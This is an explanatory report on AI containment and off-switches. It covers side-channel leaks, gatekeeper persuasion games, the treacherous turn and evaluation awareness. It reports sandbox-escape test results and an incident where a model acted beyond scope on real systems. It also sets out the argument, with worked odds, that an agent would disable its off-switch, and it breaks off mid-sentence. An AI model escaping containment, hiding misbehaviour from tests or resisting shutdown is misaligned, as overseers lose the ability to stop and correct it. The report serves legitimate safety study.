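# Whether AI boxing and off-switches still matter for safety

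## What boxing and off-switches are, and what it means to lose control

AI boxing, or containment, means running an AI system so that it can affect the outside world only through a few restricted channels that people watch. An off-switch is any technical means of stopping an AI system, such as a power cable, a command that ends a program, or a cloud account that somebody can close. Most people eventually ask why we can't just lock in or unplug an AI system that misbehaves, and whether either measure would help once the system has escaped.

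How hard it is to shut down an AI system depends largely on where it is running. In Hall's *What even is an AI kill switch?* (2026), Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, says that at a local level "you literally unplug a cable", but that doing it on a global scale is "an almost impossible thing to do". Both remarks seem right, and most of the interesting cases fall between local and global shutdown.

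### The basic terms

Weights are the learned numbers that make up a model, the part of an AI system that turns inputs into outputs. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model, and deleting one copy leaves the others intact, so publishing weights can't be undone. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, warns that a model's risks spread "internationally and irreversibly" after its weights are published.

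An agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by taking actions. A chatbot asked about trains lists departure times, while an agent asked for a ticket opens a browser, compares fares, fills in the form and pays. Stopping a chatbot halfway through a reply leaves an unfinished sentence, but stopping an agent halfway through arranging a trip may leave the user with a train ticket and no hotel.

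Boxing an AI is like holding an exam in a hall where phones and books are banned and only the answer sheets leave, collected by an invigilator. For software, the box is usually a sandbox, an isolated computing environment for running or testing a program or model. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) defines two things that a box restricts. "Affordances" are the opportunities that the surroundings offer a system, such as a network connection, and "permissions" are what the system is authorised to do with them. In *AI Boxing (Containment)*, an encyclopedia-style entry, Bloom and Multicore ask whether people can cut the system off from the world, and whether they can keep it from talking them into letting it out. The person who could open the box, and whom the system might try to persuade, is called the gatekeeper.

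For the off-switch, think of the red button at the foot of an escalator. Anyone can press it, and the escalator has no say in the matter. AI systems don't generally come with a single red button, and Eran Kahana, a Stanford legal scholar whom Hall interviewed, prefers to speak of "an ecosystem of actions" that stop a system, isolate it or safely reduce what it does. ("Kill switch" is the popular name, and a bill before the US Congress, the AI Kill Switch Act, has adopted it.)

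Interruptibility means that people can stop or override a system without the system learning to avoid or seek the interruption. Suppose a robot vacuum cleaner learns from a score for how much floor it covers, and its owner lifts it off the rug every evening at six. If it learns to be under the sofa by five to six, its off-switch still works, but it is not interruptible. The Singapore Consensus uses the word more broadly, to mean that operators can pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions at any point, and that the agent cannot tamper with the mechanisms for doing so. An off-switch alone cannot meet this definition, because stopping an agent does not undo actions it has already taken, such as sending an email.

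Corrigibility is a system's disposition to let people correct it or shut it down, and to keep the means of doing so working. An employee whose project is being cancelled shows both parts of this disposition if she willingly hands over the passwords and also mentions that her manager's login has expired. A system that never resists the off-button, but keeps running without telling anyone that the button's wire has come loose, is only partly corrigible.

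Boxing limits what a system can do, an off-switch ends what it is doing, and alignment (the work of getting a system's goals to match what people intend) shapes what it tries to do. Boxing an email assistant, for example, might mean letting it write drafts without giving it access to the "send" function. The off-switch is whatever lets the user end the session when the drafts turn strange. The assistant is aligned if it is trying to write what the user wants. People can't be sure that a system is aligned, so they want safeguards that work even when alignment has failed. If they could be sure, they would have much less need for a box or an off-switch, at least as protection against the system's own intentions.

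### Where the ideas come from

The first well-known mention of an off-switch for thinking machines is half a joke. In a BBC radio talk in May 1951, the mathematician Alan Turing considered machines that might think better than people do. He said that even if people could keep such machines subservient, "for instance by turning off the power at strategic moments", the species ought to feel greatly humbled. Turing assumed only for the sake of argument that the switch would work. In another talk from about the same time, he did not mention the switch and expected the machines to take control at some stage, as in Samuel Butler's 1872 novel *Erewhon*.

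Boxing has a more practical origin, in computer security. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, asked how a customer can run somebody else's program on confidential data and be certain that it doesn't pass the data back to the program's owner. For example, a firm might feed its salary list to a payroll program it didn't write. Lampson lists some obvious leaks, such as writing the data to a file that the owner can open later, and some less obvious ones. The program can encode a few bits in the bill for its services, which the owner has to see. It can also alternate between heavy computing and heavy disk use, so that another program on the same machine can detect the changes in speed and decode them as a message. With suitable coding, any effect on the machine's speed, however small, is enough to send the message reliably, though perhaps very slowly.

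Lampson's rule of total isolation would stop all of this by forbidding the confined program to call any other program. He thought the rule "quite impractical", since on a shared computer even ordinary reading and writing goes through other software. As a fallback, he proposed confining every program that the confined one calls, unless the customer trusts it. The customer, rather than the program, must also determine what goes into any channel that remains open, including the bill. A customer who finds this too expensive can accept some leakage and limit its rate.

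The same trade-off applies to AI, because a system that nobody can get anything out of is useless. But Lampson's program was leaking information for a dishonest owner outside, whereas in AI boxing the worry is that the program may itself be trying to get something out, possibly through the person reading its answers.

In the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom divided methods of controlling AI into capability control, which limits what an AI can do, and motivation selection, which shapes what it wants. *Superintelligence 13*, a reading-group guide to the relevant chapter, lists boxing as a capability control, along with incentives to cooperate, "stunting" (deliberately limiting an AI's abilities or information) and tripwires, which are tests that run without the AI's knowledge and shut it down if it crosses some boundary. The guide doesn't list off-switches separately,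 but a tripwire is in effect an automatic off-switch.

The guide argues that boxing, stunting and tripwires seem only to stall a superintelligence, and that while a careful developer stalls, a less careful one may build an AI without such restraints. But it adds that a contained AI might be nearly as useful as a trustworthy one, or might at least help people reach a safer position. According to John Danaher's summary of Bostrom for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), people would have to put either kind of control in place before an AI becomes superintelligent, because afterwards it could have a decisive advantage over them.

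Not everyone thought the problem was that hard. Brian Clegg, who reviewed the book mostly favourably, complained that it gave too little thought to pulling the plug by hand, if necessary by shutting down the power station that supplies the AI. The objection is stronger than it may sound, but it assumes that the AI depends on a single power station and that someone knows which one it is.

### Four situations

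This report sorts the cases below by where the system is running, using its own ordering rather than a standard one. In the invented example, a company trains an agent to find and repair flaws in computer code.

1. In the box. The agent runs on a machine with no internet connection. It reads the code that engineers load onto the machine and writes its proposed repairs to a file, and an engineer reads the file before anyone uses it.
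2. Out of the box, but on its developer's machines. Finding flaws in software is the agent's job, and it finds one in the sandbox. Soon it is starting programs on other computers in the company's data centre. Nobody intended this, but all of those computers belong to the company, whose staff can cut the power to every one.
3. On other people's machines, at known places. The agent comes across a password and uses it to copy its weights to a server at an outside cloud provider. The company can see from its logs where the copy went. It can't unplug that server, so it has to ask the provider.
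4. Spread, hidden or defended. Copies now run on hijacked computers in a dozen countries, and nobody has a full list. Or there is just one copy at a well-known address, and whoever owns the building refuses to turn it off.

Copying a file leaves the original in place, so the agent can enter the next situation without leaving the previous one. By the end of the story it could be in all four at once, and switching off the copy in the data centre would not stop the others.

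A system can also move down the list without escaping or misbehaving. A company that lets customers run its model in their own data centres has already put it on other people's machines. If it publishes the weights, there will be copies that nobody can count within an afternoon or so. Companies often publish the weights of quite strong models. The Singapore Consensus puts models with public weights only 3 to 12 months behind the frontier, depending on the capability.

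### Senses of "loss of control"

People use "loss of control" for anything from a coding assistant that ignores an instruction to the extinction of humanity. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a study of how to detect loss-of-control events from public information, quotes a policy practitioner who calls the term "poorly defined to date".

The narrow sense of "loss of control" covers only cases that are very hard to undo. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines it as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, where regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". The 2025 edition instead said "no clear path to regaining control", wording that the Singapore Consensus still uses. Stix and colleagues pointed out that the older wording left it unclear whether a case would count if control was regained at ruinous cost, which the new wording does include. *AI Loss of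 Control Incident Management* (2026) bases its whole scheme on the difference between "extremely costly" and "impossible", which is sensible because a response team can help only if recovery is possible.

The wide sense needs much less. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI speaks of humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) sets the bar at about the same height: developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system's behaviour. On this reading loss of control has already happened, and more than once. Stix and colleagues give the case of a coding system that wiped a company's entire production database after explicit instructions to change nothing. On the narrow reading that was no loss of control at all, because getting the system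 back under control was simple. (Getting the data back is another matter.)

Stix and colleagues propose three degrees of loss of control. "Deviation" causes some harm and is fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and is difficult, though possible, to contain. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, as with human extinction. They searched 130 works and found 40 loss-of-control scenarios, of which only 12 were concrete enough to estimate the damage in dollars. They set the line between deviation and bounded loss of control at about $1.4 billion of damage, a figure adapted from a US government risk assessment.

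The degrees are useful as vocabulary, but the graph they are based on is less reliable. Its axes are supposed to show severity and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm), yet both numbers come from the same damage estimate. The graph therefore can't distinguish a disaster that somebody stopped within an hour from a slow one that nobody could stop, which is the difference an off-switch would make.

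Some writers use an even broader definition that includes gradual loss of control, in which no AI escapes but people hand over more and more decisions because the systems seem trustworthy or because competitors are doing the same. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausible goals and reliably achieve them, and concludes that the potential for losing it has long existed, with AI far below superintelligence. That may well be right, but boxes and off-switches are poor tools for this problem, because few people would box a system they are happy to obey.

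From here on, "loss of control" has an intermediate sense: a system acts against its operators' intentions, and they cannot promptly stop or correct it. This is separate from where the system is running. An agent loose in its developer's own data centre is out of control if nobody there can find the right processes to end. A copy on a rented server may be out of the developer's control but still under the control of the provider, who can delete it in a minute. Chin and colleagues make the general point that control is always relative to who is supposed to have it.

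They also describe control as a loop with three functions: sensing what is going on, deciding what to do, and intervening. An off-switch is one way of intervening, so a working one is part of having control, though it doesn't help an operator who hasn't noticed that anything is wrong. The EU's Code also names the ability to shut a model down in its definition of loss of control.

People often claim that boxing and off-switches matter only after control is lost, because a system that does what its operators intend needs neither. Others claim they are useless by then, because a system that is out of control has already got past them.

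## How containment works and where it fails

A boxed AI can affect the outside world only through machinery, a network, software it shares with other programs, the physical behaviour of its computer, or a person who reads its answers. People who build boxes restrict these channels one at a time, and nearly every restriction also prevents the AI from doing some useful work.

### Channel by channel

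Restricting physical access is the easiest form of containment to picture. Bloom and Multicore start their list of boxing strategies with isolating the AI physically and giving it no control of any machinery. In practice this means a locked room, few people with keys, and computers without wireless cards or working USB ports. An AI in such a room can't operate a laboratory robot, and staff have to carry in every software update by hand. These restrictions are a nuisance for a system that only writes text, but they prevent a system built to run a warehouse from doing its job.

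Cutting the network connection probably hurts more systems. Without one, a coding agent can't download the software libraries that most programs depend on, and a research agent can't look anything up. Developers can compromise by allowing a short list of sites or providing a stored copy of part of the web, though the copy will go out of date. "Read-only" access to the live internet still lets a system send information out, because a browser fetches a page by sending a request to a server, and that request can carry a message.

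Methods of isolating a program differ in how much software it shares with the rest of the machine. A container gives a program a private view of the files and the network, but the program still calls on the same kernel (the core of the operating system) as everything else on the machine. gVisor, a tool from Google, adds a substitute kernel in between that handles most of those calls itself. A virtual machine imitates an entire computer with its own operating system. Each of these methods exposes the boxed program to less shared code than the one before, so fewer flaws can let it escape, but the program usually runs slower or needs more memory. A separate physical computer shares the least, but a company running a hundred thousand agents at once will not buy one for each agent.

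Side channels are signals that a system's designers did not intend, such as power use, heat, radio emissions and the changes in speed that worried Lampson. To reduce them, a developer can give the AI its own hardware, put a Faraday cage (a metal enclosure that blocks radio waves) around it, and release answers only at fixed times. Fixed release times waste computing power, because a machine that answers every question after exactly ten minutes sits idle after the easy ones. Lampson's fallback of limiting the rate of a leak may be enough, depending on what might leak. At one bit per second, a terabyte of weights would take about 250,000 years to get out, while a 128-bit encryption key would take just over two minutes.

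The last channel, the answers people read, has to stay open, but developers can narrow it by limiting the length of an answer, allowing only a fixed set of replies, or having someone else check each answer first. These limits make a system less useful for some tasks than for others. A chess adviser can still give good advice if it can only name legal moves, but a drug designer that can only reply "yes" or "no" is of little use.

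### The gatekeeper

People who first hear about boxing are often sure they would never open the box, so the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky offered to test them. He would play the AI in a private text chat lasting at least two hours, and the other person would play the gatekeeper. If the AI was still in the box at the end, he would pay the gatekeeper a small sum. He played Nathan Russell for $10 in March 2002 and David McFadzean for $20 that July.

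Those two games had no agreed rules except secrecy and the two-hour minimum. Yudkowsky wrote fuller rules afterwards, and says he had voluntarily followed the ones that applied to him. The AI player wins only if the gatekeeper knowingly and willingly lets the AI out, so tricking him into typing "You are out" doesn't count. The AI player can't offer real money or make real threats, but may lie, plead and promise anything within the game. The gatekeeper can resist by any means, including bad logic and flat refusal, as long as he keeps talking. He can't consult friends, insist on a committee or stall by demanding proof, because the AI player decides how every test turns out. For example, if the gatekeeper asks for a cure for cancer, the AI player can say it has provided one, and within the game the cure works.

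Both of the 2002 gatekeepers let the AI out. Yudkowsky wrote in a 2008 essay that he had since played three more games, for much higher stakes, winning one and losing two. Bloom and Multicore record 26 games by Justin Corwin, who won many but not all. Corwin approached his subjects and set no time limit, while Yudkowsky's gatekeepers had come to him. In *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again!*, a later player, Tuxedage, reports winning once as gatekeeper and once as the AI, and calls the AI's task "ridiculously easy". He also found Yudkowsky's rules lacking and wrote changes to them. Gatekeepers have published accounts too, such as *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper*, whose author lost.

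Almost nobody has published a transcript. The rules forbid either player to reveal anything except the outcome, unless both agree. Yudkowsky's reason is that a reader who saw the winning argument would say "I wouldn't have been convinced by that", and go on believing that no argument could work. This is plausible, but the secrecy also means that outsiders can't tell whether a gatekeeper gave in to an argument, to exhaustion, or to the thought that a loss would make people take AI risk more seriously. It also prevents anyone from using the games to work out which defences would have held.

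The games show that some people who had been confident they would refuse changed their minds after a few hours of text from another person. A far more capable persuader would presumably do at least as well. But a real gatekeeper would have much more at stake than a player's ten dollars and some pride, and might be harder to persuade. The players were also few and self-selected. Yudkowsky himself calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence", which seems right.

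The game is also an unusual model of a real box because one person makes the whole decision and has to keep talking to the AI. A laboratory can let one group read the AI's answers and give the power to release it to another group that never talks to it. It can also require several people to agree and let any of them leave the conversation. Yudkowsky suggested committees of gatekeepers as a variant but had no time to run one. These precautions add salaries and delay, but they are much less of a burden than cutting off the network would be.

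In Yudkowsky's AI-box game, the AI player doesn't win if the gatekeeper merely accepts a blueprint for a dangerous device or grants an "input-only" internet connection that can send requests. He excluded these cases because he was testing persuasion, but noted that a real AI could obviously use them to escape. For current systems, these routes look like the more common risk, since an engineer who would never agree to release an AI may still run dozens of pieces of its code in a morning.

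### Oracles

One response is to build an AI that only answers questions. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom analysed this design, which they call an Oracle AI, in *Thinking inside the box* (2012). An oracle could not act physically or spend money. If asked how to stop a bridge from swaying, it would describe a damper, and people would decide whether to build one.

"Thinking Inside the Box" examines the oracle, an AI that only answers questions, as one narrow approach to AI safety. The general problem had proved harder than people expected, and the paper finds that even this approach is difficult. An oracle's answers are still actions of a kind, because people ask questions in order to act on the answers. If a finance minister asks whether a bank will fail this month and the oracle accurately answers "yes", news of that one-word answer could start the run that makes it true.

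Bloom and Multicore list several precautions that suit an oracle. Operators can limit its inputs and outputs. They can reset its memory periodically, so that it can't spend months winning over the same technician. They can also place a simulated world between the AI and the real one, in the hope that hostile plans will show up there first. But if the system forgets everything between questions, it can't carry out a long project, and someone has to explain the task again each time.

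Checking an oracle's answers is harder than restricting them. People can test a proposed damper on a model bridge, but an economic policy or a new kind of medicine may be too complicated for anyone to follow. They must then either trust the oracle or discard its answer. This makes an oracle least useful for problems where people most need an intelligence greater than their own. It works best when checking an answer is much easier than finding it, as with many mathematical proofs.

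### A perfect checker would solve the halting problem

If human gatekeepers are too easy to persuade, a program might replace them. It would check everything the AI was about to run and block only what was harmful. In *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016) argue that no such program can be perfect. The *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* published their argument in 2021, and people still cite it as a proof that boxing is impossible.

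The proof by Alfonseca and colleagues relies on the halting problem, the problem of deciding whether any given computer program will eventually stop or run for ever on a given input. Alan Turing and Alonzo Church showed in the 1930s that no general procedure can do this for every program and every input. Alfonseca and colleagues show that a perfect harm-checker could be used to solve the halting problem, so no such checker can exist.

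1. Assume that a perfect checker exists, and call it Harm(R, D). For any program R and any input D, it always finishes, and it answers "true" if running R on D would harm people and "false" otherwise.
2. Take any program T and input I. T runs in isolation, so running it hurts nobody, but no one knows whether it ever halts.
3. Write a new program, HaltHarm, that first runs T on I and then carries out some act that harms people and takes a finite time.
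4. The computer gets to the harmful act only if T finishes. So HaltHarm harms people if T halts on I, and harms nobody if T runs for ever.
5. Give HaltHarm to the checker. Harm(HaltHarm, (T, I)) is true exactly when T halts on I, so the checker has answered the halting question for T.
6. The same construction works for every T and I. The checker would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible, so there is no perfect checker.

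For example, T might search the whole numbers for a counterexample to an unproved conjecture and stop when it finds one. To decide whether HaltHarm is safe, the checker would have to settle the conjecture.

To extend the argument from some programs to a superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligent machine could run any program, on input as complex as the state of the world, and that at least one of its possible actions would harm people. Under these assumptions, deciding in general whether such a machine will do harm is at least as hard as the halting problem.

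The proof is sound, but it rules out only a checker that is always right about every possible program, and boxing an AI doesn't require one. *On Controllability of AI* (2020), by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, is among the most pessimistic papers on containment, yet it states that the result holds "only for arbitrary programs". A particular program can be easy to judge. For example, one that prints the date and stops is harmless.

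No general method can determine whether machines of every size will run for ever, but researchers can still settle particular cases. To convey how hard such questions are, Alfonseca and colleagues describe simple abstract computers with only five working states. About 40 of these seemed to run for ever, but nobody had proved it. In 2024, an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge settled every remaining five-state case with a computer-checked proof.

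A checker can also give a third answer, "can't tell", which the operators treat as a no. Airport security staff do the same when they keep a bag off a plane because they can't work out what is in it. Operators could likewise refuse to run HaltHarm without ever learning whether T halts. They could also cut T off after an hour, and they can find out whether it halts in that time by waiting. Under both policies, some harmless and useful programs won't run or won't finish.

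Boxing a machine in the ordinary sense requires no prediction of its behavior. Alfonseca and colleagues define a machine as "containable" if some strategy stops it when there is reason to expect harm and lets it act otherwise. Sealing a machine in a Faraday cage fails the second condition because it stops everything, harmful or not. They don't claim that the sealed machine would get out, but they object that people would forgo its enormous benefits.

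They acknowledge that formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to show that a program behaves as specified, already works on restricted classes of programs, such as those for train scheduling. They set it aside because a superintelligence would take the whole world as its input, and because the restrictions would prevent it from helping with epidemics or climate change. This is a fairly strong argument about usefulness, not computability. Nobody has defined "harms people" precisely enough to verify a large neural network against it, but developers can verify the box instead of the AI inside it. It is much easier to state and prove that a program never writes outside its own folder than that it never harms anyone.

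Alfonseca and colleagues also make a weaker side argument, citing Rice's theorem as showing that every non-trivial property of a program is undecidable, including whether it "displays superintelligence". The theorem covers only properties of what a program computes, and many others, such as its length, are easy to check. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) disputes that Rice's theorem can settle such questions about intelligent machines in general.

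### Good behaviour in a box

Even if the box holds and the AI in it behaves well for a year, it may not be safe to let out. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* calls this problem the "treacherous turn". While a system with bad aims is weak, it does best by cooperating, because cooperation gets it released. Once it is strong enough that nobody can stop it, it has no more reason to cooperate. Until then, its record may look exactly like that of a system with good aims.

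Suppose developers think a new system has a 10% chance of misbehaving outside containment, and that their test catches nine in ten such systems. If the system passes, that chance drops to about 1%. But if a bad system usually recognises the test and gives itself away only one time in twenty, a pass lowers the chance from 10% to about 9.5%, and the test report looks the same as in the first case.

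A system can behave well in a box and badly after release even if it isn't scheming. A good box removes most of the opportunities the system would have outside, so its record there is weak evidence of how it would handle them. Similarly, a cashier's clean record is weak evidence of honesty if they have never been alone with the till. Tightening the box therefore makes tests inside it less informative.

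Testers now measure whether models recognise tests. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), working for the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, used four models as research assistants in a simulated AI laboratory and looked for sabotage of safety research. They also analysed how well the models could tell an evaluation from real use, and how readily they did so. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, lists the risk that models recognise tests among the limits of its own safety case. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) warns that "evaluation awareness may be more prevalent than we believe".

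### From sealed containers to agents with tools

The first detailed engineering advice on boxing assumed that developers would keep a powerful new system sealed while they tested it. In *The AGI Containment Problem* (2016), James Babcock, János Kramár and Roman Yampolskiy asked how to build a container in which people could safely test an AI whose motives and abilities they didn't know. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that matches people at all kinds of tasks.) They worried that the AI might tamper with its test environment, copy itself to the internet or persuade its operators to do something dangerous. In 2017 they published guidelines for sandbox software that would resist leaks, manipulation of the staff and attacks from within.

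The advice still holds up well enough as engineering, but the industry didn't follow it. OpenAI let ChatGPT browse the web in 2023, and other developers connected their models to email, files and command lines. O'Rahilly and Kaviani, who work at Anthropic, write in *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (2026) that agents "routinely operate with substantial access to real software systems". They note that each permission makes an agent more useful and its mistakes more damaging. Customers pay for agents that can do things, so commercial pressure mostly favors giving them more access.

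Even testers have loosened containment to make their tests more realistic. AISI used to give models internet access by default when testing their hacking ability. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in one of these evaluations, Claude Mythos 5 took actions beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs, and that these actions affected real people and organisations. Anthropic had switched off the model's usual cybersecurity safeguards for the test. AISI no longer gives models internet access by default, which presumably makes its tests less realistic.

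So most agents today work in boxes with deliberate openings, and the practical question is what they do when they find an opening that nobody intended. (A box with openings may still be worth having, but that is a separate question.)

### How often current models reach outside

To test whether models stay contained, Anthropic's Siren evaluation gives them a routine task in a deliberately weakened sandbox and leaves something outside that would help them finish it. *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (Yang, 2026), a Chinese news report, describes 26 flawed sandboxes and more than 1,700 scenarios. The bait may be a file, a password or an imitation internet service. The model may be told to hurry or to search widely, but it is never told to leave the sandbox or authorised to use what is outside. A second, hardened sandbox surrounds the first, so a model that escapes the first is still contained.

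If a model has had no chance to misbehave, its good behavior says little about what it would do if it had one. A sensible way for testers to address this problem is to give the model an opportunity that looks real and watch what it does.

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026. When tested in a deliberately weakened sandbox, the model used credentials or files from outside it in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 39% for the older Mythos 5, according to *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026).

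These percentages depend heavily on what one counts. O'Rahilly and Kaviani write that recent Claude models reach outside in a fifth to a third of cases, but this counts attempts and can include cases in which a model looks through the hole and leaves everything alone. Yang's strict measure counts only cases in which a model used what it found without any reasonable claim to permission. That share is between 0.6% and 1.6% for the newest models and 25.8% for Mythos 5. On either measure of use, the newest models do much better than Mythos 5.

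The reason newer models do better is less clear. Anthropic thinks that training on examples of respecting boundaries may have helped, but hasn't established the cause. The other possible explanation is that newer models are better at noticing tests. Anthropic and AISI disagree about which explanation fits the similar improvement in AISI's tests, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Pogorelec reports that Mythos 5.2 said more often than other recent Claude models that it suspected it was in a test. That doesn't prove the suspicion caused its good behavior, but it makes the 3.1% harder to generalize to real use.

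Taken at face value, 3.1% is a high rate for anyone who runs agents in bulk. A thousand such scenarios would produce about 31 cases of a model using something from outside its sandbox. If the runs are independent, the chance of at least one case in *n* runs is 1 − 0.969ⁿ, which passes 50% at 23 runs and reaches about 96% at 100. At Mythos 5's rate of 39%, the chance passes 50% at two runs.

Most real sandboxes don't have a hole with something tempting behind it, so the rate in practice should be much lower than 3.1%. If one real run in a thousand offers a comparable temptation, the rate falls to about three in 100,000, and a developer with a million runs a day would still see about 31 cases daily. The one-in-a-thousand figure is invented, and the true figure could easily be ten times higher or lower. It depends on how well people build sandboxes, which the 3.1% doesn't measure.

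Real runs also aren't independent, because developers copy one sandbox configuration across thousands of them. A mistake in the configuration appears in every copy, and a long period without incidents may only mean that nobody has copied a bad configuration yet. Anthropic's own records fit this pattern. The company began searching them after OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that several of its models had broken out of a test environment. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports four cases, in about 481 million transcripts, of Claude models gaining unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. All four came from tests built by the same outside partner, which had mistakenly connected the tests to the internet while the models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access.

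Some remedies take little effort. According to Yang, attempts to reach outside the sandbox fell by 68% to 96% when models were told what kind of sandbox they were in, what was off limits, and to stop and report when they lacked permission. Anthropic also tried giving models a tool for reporting holes and automatically checking each action before it ran. With all these measures together, unauthorised use fell to zero in five models and to 0.1% in Mythos 5. At that rate, ten thousand equally tempting runs would still produce about ten cases, and Anthropic cautions that none of these measures replaces configuring the sandbox properly and patching its holes.

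## Why an AI system might prevent its own shutdown

In Anthropic's sandbox tests, the bait was always something that would help the model finish its task. Staying switched on also helps a system finish its task. According to an old argument, this alone could lead a capable system to interfere with its off-switch, even if nobody gave it the goal of surviving.

### The coffee argument

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that systems with harmless goals can still behave harmfully. His standard example is a robot whose only goal is to win at chess. In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), he writes that roboticists often calm nervous onlookers by saying "We can always unplug it!" But an unplugged robot wins no games, so a robot that ranks futures by games won will rank being unplugged very low and try to prevent it. Omohundro gives a shorter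 version of the argument in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016).

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, made the same point about a robot that fetches coffee: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". The argument has five premises, including one about how the system chooses and four others about the system.

1. The system has a goal about how the future turns out. The robot's goal is that its owner ends up with a cup of coffee. (Premise)
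2. Shutdown would make that outcome less likely. A robot that stops halfway to the kitchen brings no coffee. (Premise)
3. The system understands shutdown. Its picture of the world includes the button, what the button does, and the chance that somebody will press it. (Premise)
4. The system can affect whether shutdown happens, for instance by blocking the button or by talking its owner out of pressing it. (Premise)
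5. So at least one thing the system can do would make its goal more likely by making shutdown less likely.
6. The system picks whatever best serves its goal, all costs included. (Premise)
7. So it will prevent its shutdown whenever doing so costs less than it gains.

Survival is only instrumental in these steps, meaning that it is useful as a means to something else. The steps don't depend on fear or an instinct to live. They also work for nearly any goal, which is why people worry about them.

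The second premise has exceptions. *The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) limits the argument to goals that need the system to keep running. A robot that has already ordered the coffee from the café downstairs loses nothing if its owner switches it off. The paper also excludes systems that expect their overseers to catch their mistakes. If the robot sometimes picks up the salt instead of the sugar, and its owner usually notices, the owner's ability to switch it off may make good coffee more likely.

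Step 7 gives the system an incentive, but it may not be strong enough to act on. Say there is a 2% chance that somebody will switch the coffee robot off on the way. If the robot leaves the button alone, it succeeds 98% of the time. Suppose staff notice one in ten attempts to disable the button, and end the errand when they do. Disabling it then gives the robot only a 90% chance of success, so it should leave the button alone. But if the robot gets better at tampering and staff notice only one attempt in a hundred, its chance of success after tampering rises to 99%, and disabling the button becomes the better choice. As in Bostrom's treacherous turn, the robot's best choice changes because its skill has improved, while its goal stays the same.

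An AI could also avoid shutdown without tampering with the off button. Clark lists other methods, including making itself indispensable and influencing the people who hold the switch. An AI whose goal really is human welfare would defeat its own purpose by getting rid of people, but it might still serve that purpose, as it understands it, by persuading a few overseers never to press the button.

### Whether current systems have such goals

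Some critics think the argument treats software too much like an animal. Human Progress' *Why HAL 9000 Was Afraid to Die and Real AIs Aren't* contrasts evolved organisms with properly designed AI systems, whose goals are conditional and under outside control. The argument never relied on evolved instincts, so the contrast with evolution does not address it. The point about conditional goals is stronger, but Omohundro describes his drives as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted", so the disagreement is over how hard it is to counteract them. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, proves three theorems that suggest it is fairly hard. If an agent meets a few requirements that look harmless, it will often interfere with its off-switch, either to keep people from using it or to get them to use it, and it will accept some losses to do so.

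The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, asks what we could expect of a rational agent if we knew nothing about its desires and picked them at random. He finds a bias towards choices that leave less to chance, and another towards preserving the desires it has. But according to Clark, who quotes him on this, he doesn't find better than even odds that the agent will promote its own survival. That counts against anyone who thinks a survival drive follows from intelligence alone. It does less damage to the coffee argument, because developers don't pick goals at random. They ask for coffee or working code, and a system that is off can deliver neither. (Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, make a neighbouring objection, that rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. An agent could accept that and still mind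 being off.)

The more serious doubt, at least for today's language models, is about the first and last premises. It isn't obvious that a language model has a goal in the required sense. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) points out that a user can state a goal in a prompt, but other things also shape the output. It also isn't obvious that anything in the transformer, the design behind these models, corresponds to a rule such as "choose the action with the best expected result". *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) concedes this, then assumes such a rule for the sake of argument.

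Clark recounts two theoretical results suggesting that AI systems would avoid shutdown, but both start from assumptions about goals. In 2021, Turner and colleagues proved that in many environments most reward functions make it best to keep a range of options open, which a system can't do once it is off. Krakovna and Kramár argued in 2023 that an agent that learns some goal compatible with its training will probably avoid shutdown in a new situation. The first result is about ideal agents, and Turner himself has warned that trained systems don't necessarily pursue the reward that trained them. The second assumes that the system has learned a goal. Clark calls it an open question whether the best current models represent shutdown as a loss at all.

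For a few hours, a model working through a long coding task behaves much like a system with a goal for the code. It could ignore a stop instruction because of that goal, or for more mundane reasons, such as training that rewarded finished tasks. Experiments can measure how often models ignore stop instructions. That rate can't be predicted from the coffee argument, but the argument is a reason to expect the problem to get worse as systems become better at planning, unless their designers address it.

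### The off-switch game

Designers might make the system unsure of its goal. The chess robot is certain that winning at chess is what matters, so it can learn nothing from a person who reaches for the plug. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell, 2017) works out what changes if the robot's goal is to do what is best for a human, but it doesn't know exactly what that is.

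In the game, the robot is considering a single action. The action has some utility U for the human, which may be negative. She knows what U is, and the robot has only a range of guesses. It moves first and has three choices:

- It can act at once, bypassing the human. On average this is worth E[U], the robot's expected value for U.
- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
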